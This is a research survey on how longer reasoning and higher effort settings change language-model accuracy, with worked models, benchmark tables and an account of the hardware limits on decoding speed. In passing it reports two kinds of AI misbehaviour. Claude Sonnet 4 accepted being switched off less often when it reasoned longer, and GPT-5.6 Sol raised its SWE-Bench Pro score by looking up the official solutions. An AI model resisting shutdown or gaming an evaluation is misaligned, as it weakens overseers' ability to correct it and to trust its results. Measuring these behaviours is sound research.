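All the settings in the table involve some thinking, so the table doesn't show the steep initial rise in accuracy. *ReasonLab* (2026) compares reasoning with no reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points to GPT-5.4's accuracy and 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 4's. Raising the thinking budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. This is partly because the models used just 7–20% of their budget at the medium setting, so few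 chains were long enough for a higher limit to matter.

### A model of required lengths

A simple model reproduces this shape. Suppose that every problem needs a certain number of thinking tokens, that the language model solves it whenever the budget is at least that large, and that some problems are beyond it at any length. Accuracy with a budget of n tokens is then

f(n) = C × (share of the solvable problems that need at most n tokens),

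where the ceiling C is the share of all problems that the language model can solve at all.

Required lengths are likely to differ by large factors, so it makes sense to measure their spread in doublings. Say they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis (a log-normal distribution), with a median of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The formula becomes

f(n) = C × Φ(log₂(n/2,000)/1.5),

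where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. A budget of 8,000 tokens is two doublings above the median, or 1.33 standard deviations, and 91% of the distribution lies below that point.

| Budget (tokens) | Share of the ceiling | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 16 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 25 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 25 |
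| 8,000 | 91% | 16 |
| 16,000 | 98% | 7 |
| 32,000 | 99.6% | 2 |

If the ceiling is 80%, accuracy is 60% at 4,000 tokens and 78% at 16,000. Around the median, each doubling adds a quarter of the ceiling, which produces the nearly straight stretch. The curve starts steeply when the horizontal axis shows plain token counts, because the first 2,000 tokens add half of the ceiling and the next 14,000 add most of the rest. The last column also shows roughly how much accuracy would rise if decoding speed doubled.

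At its steepest, the curve gains about 0.4C/σ points per doubling of tokens, where C is the accuracy ceiling and σ is the standard deviation, in doublings, of the tokens that problems require. With a ceiling of 100% and σ = 1.5, that is 27 points, several times the slopes of the frontier models. A slope of 5 points would require σ = 8, meaning that a problem one standard deviation above the median needs 256 times as many tokens as the median problem. More likely, even the low effort settings allow enough tokens for most of the problems these models can solve, so the settings cover only the flatter, upper part of the curve.

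Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the idea that each question requires a certain length of reasoning, which they call its token complexity. They gave several models 31 different instructions for writing out their reasoning, such as using only bullet points or at most a certain number of words, and ran them on three sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they looked for the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that produced more than about 53 tokens, and wrong with those that produced fewer. Across all models and test sets, the best thresholds correctly classified about 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

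These percentages are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they tested it on, and a question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits a threshold perfectly. In the results they list, answers averaged a few hundred tokens at most, far fewer than current reasoning models write, but they cover the early part of the curve well. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 42% with an average of 10 tokens, 79% with 189 and 81% with 586.

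The required-length model leaves out several things. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same problem might take 1,500 tokens on one attempt and 4,000 on the next. The chance of solving it then rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Some answers are also right without enough thinking, since guessing on four options gives 25%. Adding a floor f₀ takes care of that:

f(n) = f₀ + (C − f₀) × (share of needs met).

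The required length depends on the grading rule as well, because a hard cut-off requires the chain to finish and budget forcing doesn't.

In this model, accuracy also never falls as thinking gets longer, though in practice it sometimes does. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) allows for this by giving each question a "reasoning utility", a hidden quantity that determines whether the answer is right. This utility is zero up to a threshold of τ tokens and equals α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) at longer lengths t. It peaks 1/β tokens after the threshold and then declines.

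Other formulas can also fit such data. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) fits a saturating exponential of the general form f(n) = f₀ + A(1 − e^(−bn)), where A is the total gain available and b determines how quickly it arrives. Whatever the value of b, this curve takes about 4.4 doublings to climb from 10% to 90% of its total gain. The log-normal example above takes 3.8, so five or six noisy measurements would hardly be enough to distinguish the two. The log-normal form is more flexible, because a larger σ can describe a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard problems.

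### Two measured curves

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, looked for the point where accuracy levels off. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both without a thinking limit and with budget forcing at 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 thinking tokens. The test problems were 200 from each of GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME exams of 1983 to 2024. They define the "minimum sufficient budget" as the smallest budget for which it and every larger budget preserve at least 95% of the accuracy reached without a limit.

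On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the minimum sufficient budget was 256 tokens, the smallest tested, and larger budgets hardly changed accuracy. The model may have used more than 256 tokens to solve these problems, though, because the budget limited only its thinking. The overall limit of 10,000 tokens left more than 9,700 for the answer, where the model could still work through the problem. When Nie and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B to 512 tokens for thinking and answer combined, it scored only 56.9% on GSM8K.

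The MATH-500 result is also very uncertain: its confidence interval spans the whole range of limits, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The model got 62.5% of the 200 problems right without a limit, so under the 95% rule it can lose only six problems, about the size of the sampling error.

On AIME, no budget met the definition. Without a thinking limit, 56.5% of the chains finished, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those were right. The other 43.5% were still running at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them gave a right answer. A problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in which chains finished. Oladri and colleagues describe the unfinished chains as never converging, whatever the budget. Many may well have been stuck in loops, but a chain that needed 15,000 tokens would look the same under a 10,000-token ceiling.

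*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows the log-linear stretch more clearly. A looped transformer sends a token through the same layers several times before it produces the next one. The researchers trained several looped versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an ordinary version, on the same data. Each version answered each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 32 times, giving 2,880 answers per version. The researchers then cut the answers off at seven lengths from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and scored them again. Because there are so many answers, and every point on a curve uses the same ones, the curves are much smoother than those from single runs.

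Accuracy rose roughly linearly with log₂ of the decoding compute per answer. The ordinary model gained 1.79 points per doubling of compute, with an R² of 0.955 (1 would be a perfect fit). The looped models gained between 2.12 and 2.74 points, and the two designs with a reported fit, Ouro and Huginn, had R² values of 0.997 and 0.994. Despite their steeper slopes, Ouro and Huginn were less accurate than the ordinary model wherever their compute ranges overlapped with its range.

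Doubling the tokens more than doubles the compute, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more compute. A 16,384-token answer is four times as long as a 4,096-token one but takes about 5.4 times as much compute, based on the figures that You and colleagues list for the ordinary model.

### Where the straight line ends

When You and colleagues extended the cut-off to 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model stopped improving at 12.0%. Each doubling up to that point had added 1.79 points, about 15% of that ceiling, so the gains could not have continued at that rate for long. At the same rate, the model would have needed another 49 doublings to reach 100%, or more than 500 trillion times as much compute.

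A close fit over a limited range is weak evidence of what happens outside it. In the worked example above, a straight line fitted to the results for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens has an R² of 0.99. At 16,000 tokens, that line predicts 116% of the ceiling, but the correct value is 98%. Below about 430 tokens, it predicts negative accuracy. The middle of almost any S-shaped curve looks straight, so finding where the curve bends requires measurements beyond the bend.

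An apparent plateau can also be an artifact of the experiment. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models as agents that must make discoveries in simulated environments. At default effort, with a cap of 16,384 tokens per call, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 hard tasks. At maximum effort, with a cap of 393,216 tokens, it solved 57. The effort setting and the cap changed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but the first score was evidently far below what the model could achieve.

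### How difficulty and model strength move the curve

Harder problems need longer chains of thought to reach the same accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested five large models under a range of token limits. On AIME 2025, all five scored 0% once the limit fell below about 4,000 tokens. On the easier MATH-500, one of them still scored 48.6% with a limit of 1,000. In another comparison from the paper, Kimi-1T-32B scored 0% on AIME, where it averaged 2,048 tokens, apparently the limit. It scored 63.4% on MATH-500, where it averaged 1,342 tokens.

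*Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds a smaller shift between easier tests. Accuracy on GSM8K is near its ceiling with a budget of 512 reasoning tokens, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro is still rising past 1,024. The same happens with computer-use agents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at medium effort came within two points of its "xhigh" score on OSWorld, but on the harder OSWorld2, going from medium to high effort added 7.8 points.

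The required length depends on how the model writes as well as on the problem. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-8B to leave out redundant reasoning, which cut its average answer on four mathematics tests from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. Such training shifts the whole accuracy curve toward shorter answers, here by about a factor of four. Under a deadline, that could help as much as a machine four times as fast.

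Stronger models are more accurate at the start because they can solve more problems with little or no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that without a chain of thought, Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Longer thinking can therefore add little to a strong model's accuracy on an easy task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can pick the right meaning of a word in context. More reasoning effort raised the small GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%.

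On hard tests, stronger models differ mainly in that their accuracy levels off at a higher point. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the ordinary models that You and colleagues trained averaged 12.0% on the three AIME exams with 1.7 billion parameters, 45.9% with 4 billion and 59.8% with 8 billion. The two larger models were also trained on more data, so size may not account for the whole difference. More thinking time would not have closed the gap for the smallest model, because its accuracy had already stopped rising.

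The software around a model can change the curve just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two programs that connect the model to the same interactive test. The first lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with it Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max. The second also preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, and with it Astra scored between 98.0% and 99.9% at every setting from low to max.

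## When does longer thinking fail to help, or lower accuracy?

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a consistent inverted U, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. But the reasoning chains in these studies are long for different reasons. Sometimes a program makes the model continue after the model has tried to stop. Sometimes the model writes a long chain unprompted, often because the question is hard. On some tasks, more reasoning also helps little. A faster machine lets a model finish more of the reasoning it would have done anyway, so declines caused by forced continuation are weak evidence about the effect of speed.

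### Forcing a model to continue

Muennighoff and colleagues got a model to solve two more AIME problems by preventing it from ending its reasoning and appending "Wait". Wu tried this on AIME 2024 with four other models and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after two "Waits" | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" | Answers unchanged by the second |
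|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The first "Wait" changed about one in 90 answers from the distilled model, the strongest of the four. After the second "Wait", 55.6% of its responses repeated the previous one word for word. The weaker models gained at most two or three points, which is within the noise.

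Wu appended "Wait" to the s1 model's reasoning up to seven times to keep it thinking. Accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because the model kept switching its answer to one problem. In a simpler example, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger gave the wrong answer, corrected it after one "Wait", and went back to the wrong answer after another. A program without access to the right answer can't determine when to stop adding "Wait".

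Forcing a model to think even longer can lower its accuracy substantially. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every benchmark. In their main example, which appears to be the smallest model on GSM8K, it rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. A 17-point drop on a test of more than 1,300 questions is too large to be noise. However, the points below each model's normal thinking length come from limiting its reasoning, and those above it from appending "Wait", so part of the rise may reflect less truncation.

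Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain a mirage, and explain it with a model in which answers are numbers. The language model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward is another bell curve with standard deviation w. Their centers are a distance d apart. The average reward is then

R = e^(−d²/(2V)) / √(2πV), where V = s² + w².

R is largest when V = d². If d = 3 and w = 1, R rises from 0.030 at s = 1 to 0.081 at s = 2.8, then falls to 0.046 at s = 8. A model whose typical answer is wrong can therefore score better just by answering more randomly, until its answers are too scattered. In support of this, they found that appending "Wait" made the smallest model's answers more varied.

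This would explain the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the early gains are an illusion. The model assumes that longer thinking never moves the center of the distribution toward the right answer, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in an appendix. Each time a model finished early, a program cut the response where it began to conclude, appended "Wait" and let the model continue, up to 20 times. For a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024, this raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy fell steadily. At 60 tokens per second, the extra reasoning would take more than two minutes.

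In one geometry problem, the model reached the correct answer, 113, and confirmed it after two forced restarts. After the third, it reconsidered steps it had already settled, found a conflict between two of its own calculations, and gave 15 as its final answer.

Forcing seems to do less harm in larger models. In the paper's overall comparison, which averages 128 samples per problem, it lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 29.3% to 24.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 54.4% to 50.1% for the 7-billion one. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.2% for the 14-billion model and didn't change for Wu's 32-billion model.

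Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, find a very small decline in accuracy after long thinking in two 32-billion-parameter models. On 60 AIME problems, the distilled DeepSeek model scored 53.8% with 8,000 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000, a final drop of about half a problem.

They also counted how often answers changed between right and wrong, and concluded that thinking becomes harmful on average at about 7,000 tokens. But these counts don't match the accuracy scores. From 8,000 tokens onward, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, yet accuracy was 1.1 points higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The scores therefore support a plateau much better than a decline starting at 7,000 tokens.

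### Long answers and hard questions

When models decide how long to think, their longer answers are wrong more often. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply as answers got longer, based on 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems from a 4-billion-parameter model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier result that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. But models also write more on harder questions, which can produce this pattern even if the extra thinking helps.

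Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right using about 2,000 tokens each. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% of them right using about 10,000 tokens each. Accuracy is then 90% for the short answers and 30% for the long ones. But if the model had to stop at 2,000 tokens, it might get only 5% of the hard questions right, so longer thinking would help a lot on those questions.

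Zhou and colleagues try to show that the drop in accuracy they found isn't caused by forcing the model to think longer. Among answers that the distilled model made long without forcing, accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000. But these groups cover different mixes of problems, and the harder problems probably produced more of the longest answers, so difficulty may explain some of this drop.

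One remedy is to compare several answers to the same question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, sampled five answers per question, ranked them by length, and calculated accuracy at each rank, so every rank covered the same questions. But a model that makes a mistake early may write more while trying to recover, in which case the mistake caused the extra length.

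Another approach, used in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), is to stop a single chain at many points and ask for an answer at each, which holds both the question and the attempt fixed. The paper measures overthinking as the gap between the best accuracy at any stopping point and the accuracy at the end. This gap cannot be negative, and chance alone can make it positive. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 20 points, and the experimenter estimated it from ten independent answers per point, the best point would show about 80% on average.

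The cleanest test is to vary how much a model thinks about the same questions, for example through an effort setting or an instruction. Gema and colleagues also did this, combining a stated token budget with phrases such as "think harder" for some models and using the low, medium and high effort settings for OpenAI's.

### Tasks that gain little from reasoning

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. They therefore designed tasks on which it might, and tested nine models from 2025.

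The simplest tasks on which longer thinking can lower accuracy are counting questions with distractions. A prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or riddles, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time with long reasoning, whether the researchers assigned the length or the model chose it. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the length, its accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. It showed no such drop when the researchers assigned the length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

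With snippets of Python code as distractions, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved with more assigned reasoning. In a third version, trivial questions resembled famous puzzles. One question mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate with more assigned reasoning. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, perhaps because the distractions hid the question's resemblance to a familiar puzzle.

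The next task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Results for the other models were mixed. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, predictions improved and the decline mostly disappeared.

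The researchers also used 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which the model works out who has which property from a list of clues. When the models chose how long to think, longer attempts were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1. When the researchers assigned the length, the pattern was much less consistent. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the length increased, while o3 improved on the largest grids. Gema and colleagues infer that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves. But longer attempts would also be less accurate if attempts that go wrong become long. The counting results for Opus 4 are stronger evidence that length itself can lower accuracy.

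The last group of tasks concerns safety rather than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the most reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Most other safety tasks showed no clear trend.

Factual recall is a more common case. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without access to outside sources, on three sets of factual questions. Most models gained little or nothing from longer thinking. o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained three to five points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort.

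Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Accuracy can stay flat while wrong answers increase because models may also decline to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had left unanswered at lower reasoning effort. In one example, the model first guessed that an event happened "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and treated the date as fairly certain.

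Zhao and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable. You can't work out a stranger's birthday from the question, so if the model's weights don't contain the date, more computation with the same weights can't supply it. Thinking may still help a model retrieve or combine facts it knows, which could explain GPT-5's early gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro also improved by more than six points on SimpleQA as their budgets grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller budgets left their reasoning unfinished.

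Longer thinking also helps little when a model lacks the visual information it needs. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to "xhigh" multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. According to the paper, the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, so they have nothing useful to reason about.

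Longer reasoning can also make a model too ready to answer questions that have no determinable answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) includes such questions, and the correct response is to recognize that they can't be answered. Accuracy on them was 77.1% with direct answers and fell at each of four increasing levels of assigned reasoning, reaching 62.1% at the highest. Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on control questions that did have an answer.

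### Do current models still get worse?

The best recent test is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, which runs eight models from 2026 on the same tasks at several effort settings. The table shows six of the models. The top setting is "xhigh" for the GPT models and "max" for the others. AIME scores are averaged over ten attempts per problem. Terminal-Bench scores come from one attempt at each of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line.

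| Model | AIME 2026: low | High | Top | Terminal-Bench: low | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Inkling | 77.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
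| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

On AIME, accuracy mostly rises and then levels off, and DeepSeek's two-point drop is well within the uncertainty. The drops on Terminal-Bench are larger but also weak evidence. When raised from high to xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, which could easily happen by chance. On another coding benchmark, which was repeated four times, higher effort lost previously solved tasks at about the rate expected from chance. Terminal-Bench also has a time limit for each task, so some high-effort runs may have failed because they ran out of time.

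Some gains from higher effort also come from looking up answers. On 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh. But the project histories contained the official solutions, and the model looked them up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. With the histories removed and internet access restricted, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

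Other 2026 results mostly show gains or plateaus. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 answered 85.0% of the longest logic problems correctly at medium effort and 94.0% at high. In the basic version of *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.40 tasks at lower effort and 5.00 at higher effort. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately as effort increased up to the high setting, but xhigh brought no further improvement.

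Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the clearest recent decline in accuracy, on *CaveBench*, the physical-reasoning test. GPT-6.1 Sol improved overall on the same questions, but not on every topic. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in loaded materials. Each topic has ten questions, so the drop amounts to two questions. *CaveBench* suggests that, with more effort, a model may consider more details of an image without interpreting them correctly.

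On tasks that reward reasoning, the accuracy of current frontier models usually levels off as they think longer, and clear declines seem to be limited to certain models and tasks. These studies don't repeat Gema and colleagues' distraction tasks, so they can't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness. Declines may also be more common than these studies suggest. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents, in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

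### Raising the ceiling

A plateau may also result from how a model was trained or how it reads its own reasoning. In Aghajohari and colleagues' Delethink method, a model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes most of the reasoning and keeps the question, the first hundred or so tokens, and roughly the last 4,000. The model continues from the remaining text, which has to contain anything it needs later.

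Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model were trained with a total budget of 24,000 tokens each, one using Delethink and the other using ordinary, uninterrupted reasoning. Both improved as the test budget grew to 24,000 tokens. Beyond that, the ordinary version leveled off, while the Delethink version kept improving up to 128,000. On AIME 2025, longer chains made the Delethink version much more reliable on several problems that it rarely solved with short ones, but didn't help on others.

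Chunking helped even models that had not been trained to use it. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 with ordinary reasoning and 37.2% with chunks, whereas appending "Wait" had lowered its score to 24.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.4% to 64.1%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained only 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model given a short text behaves as if it still has room to continue, and that models may reason better over shorter texts.

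So a plateau in one experiment isn't a permanent limit on what longer thinking can do, though the evidence that training can move a model past it comes from a single small model. Generating 128,000 tokens takes about 36 minutes at 60 tokens per second and less than four minutes at 600. Faster decoding can therefore help a model much more if its accuracy keeps improving over chains that long than if it levels off at 24,000 tokens.

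### Extra seconds after the peak

If a system can stop before the deadline, a higher token limit doesn't have to lower its accuracy. Its best average accuracy with a limit of n tokens is the highest value of f at any length up to n, which stays the same once n passes the peak of f.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at around 12,000 tokens. With two seconds to the first token, the model would reach that point in 202 seconds at 60 tokens per second and in 102 seconds at 120. Both systems could therefore reach the peak within a five-minute deadline, and doubling the speed would give the same accuracy 100 seconds sooner. If the faster system had to keep thinking until the deadline, it would generate almost 36,000 tokens and might change some correct answers to wrong ones.

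## What sets decoding speed, and which speed matters for one answer?

When a model generates a single chain of thought, its speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware can read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The processor uses nearly all of them to compute each token. There are far too many to fit in the small, fast memory inside an ordinary processor, so it has to fetch them from main memory again for every token.

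### Memory bandwidth and a single chain

Take a model with 32 billion parameters in 16-bit form. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take up 64 GB. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many providers use, reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading the weights once takes 64/3,350 seconds, or about 19 milliseconds, so the speed of one chain can't exceed

r = bandwidth / bytes read per token = 3,350/64 ≈ 52 tokens per second.

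For each token, the arithmetic takes much less time than reading the model's weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the speed limit each sets for a 7-billion-parameter model on an older GPU, the A100. Reading 14 GB of weights at 2,039 GB per second takes about 7 milliseconds, which allows roughly 145 tokens per second. Each token needs about 14 billion operations, and the A100 can do 312 trillion per second, enough for about 22,000 tokens per second. With a single chain, the arithmetic units would be busy less than 1% of the time.

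*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this with the roofline model, in which the achievable rate of computation is the smaller of the chip's peak rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations the program does per byte it reads. An A100 needs about 150 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. Decoding one chain takes about one operation per byte, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026). Reading a prompt takes many more operations per byte, because the chip reads the weights once for all of the prompt's tokens.

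Real systems run below this ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a small L4 GPU reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth when decoding one chain, but an H100 reached only 27%. The paper attributes the H100's gap to the time the CPU takes to launch each program on the GPU, which matters more when reading from memory is fast. A GPU with three times the bandwidth may therefore be much less than three times as fast. The 22.7 tokens per second that Wang and colleagues measured for s1.1-32B would be 43% of the H100's ceiling.

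Storing the weights in fewer bits can raise the ceiling on decoding speed, and *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes this as a source of large speedups. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 8-bit weights would allow about 105 tokens per second and 4-bit weights about 209. But compression can lower accuracy, as it did in Sukthanker and Cameron's tests with two or three bits per weight. Other methods increase speed without changing the weights, such as splitting them across several GPUs that read at the same time, or checking several proposed tokens in one pass (speculative decoding).

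### The key-value cache

To produce a token, the model also has to relate it to all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. This store is the key-value cache, and the model reads it at every step. According to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*, its size in each layer is

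2 × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

where n is the number of tokens so far, h is the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) and d is the length of the vector that each head stores. The first 2 covers keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes per stored number.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, so every token adds about 147 kilobytes to the key-value cache. The cache makes up 0.5% of the data read per step after 512 tokens and 24.2% after 32,768. If the time spent reading this data limits decoding speed, the model generates tokens about 24% more slowly at the end of a 32,768-token chain than near its start.

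For a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and the same heads, such as Qwen2.5-32B, each token adds 262 kilobytes to the cache. After 32,768 tokens, the cache holds 8.6 GB and the maximum decoding speed on an H100 falls from 52 to 46 tokens per second. A formula with constant r therefore works fairly well for a single chain.

The cache also takes up memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so 64 GB of weights leave at most 16 GB, enough for about 61,000 tokens of cache. Two chains of 32,768 tokens wouldn't fit at the same time.

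### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. According to *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026), decoding a token requires reading only the activated weights and the cache. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. A single chain can therefore run about as fast as it would on a much smaller model.

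All the experts still have to be in memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 800 GB, so it has to run on many GPUs. The savings also shrink when a server works on several chains at once, because different chains use different experts. gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 experts in each layer. If the choices were random, b chains would use a fraction 1 − (1 − 4/128)^b of the experts at each step. That is 3% for one chain, 22% for eight and 87% for 64.

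### Batching and the two kinds of speed

Since a single chain leaves the arithmetic units almost idle, servers usually process many requests together, which is called batching. At each step, the server reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for every request. It has to read a separate cache for each request, however. With b chains, W bytes of weights, K bytes of cache per chain and a bandwidth of B, the ceilings are

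per-stream speed = B/(W + bK)

aggregate throughput = bB/(W + bK).

The per-stream speed determines how long one chain of thought can get before a deadline, while the aggregate throughput determines how many chains the server can produce and how much each of them costs. For the 32-billion-parameter model on an H100, with 4,000 tokens in each chain, the formulas give these values:

| Chains at once | Per-stream speed (tokens/s) | Aggregate throughput (tokens/s) |
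|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 49 | 196 |
| 8 | 46 | 370 |
| 15 | 42 | 630 |

Fifteen chains fill the memory, but each runs only 18% slower than a single chain, so together they produce about 12 times as many tokens in the same time. Wang and colleagues similarly found that going from one chain to 16 with s1.1-32B added almost no time. At 64 chains, the caches began to slow each step slightly.

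The slowdown is much larger for small models with long chains, because their caches are large compared with their weights. In *HiKV* (2026), the cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic when Llama-3-8B serves one long-context request, and for over 90% with 64 requests. The 20% figure implies that one request's cache is about a quarter the size of the weights, so a step with 64 requests reads about 14 times as much data as a step with one. If memory reads limit speed, each request runs at about a fourteenth of the speed it would have alone, and total output grows less than fivefold.

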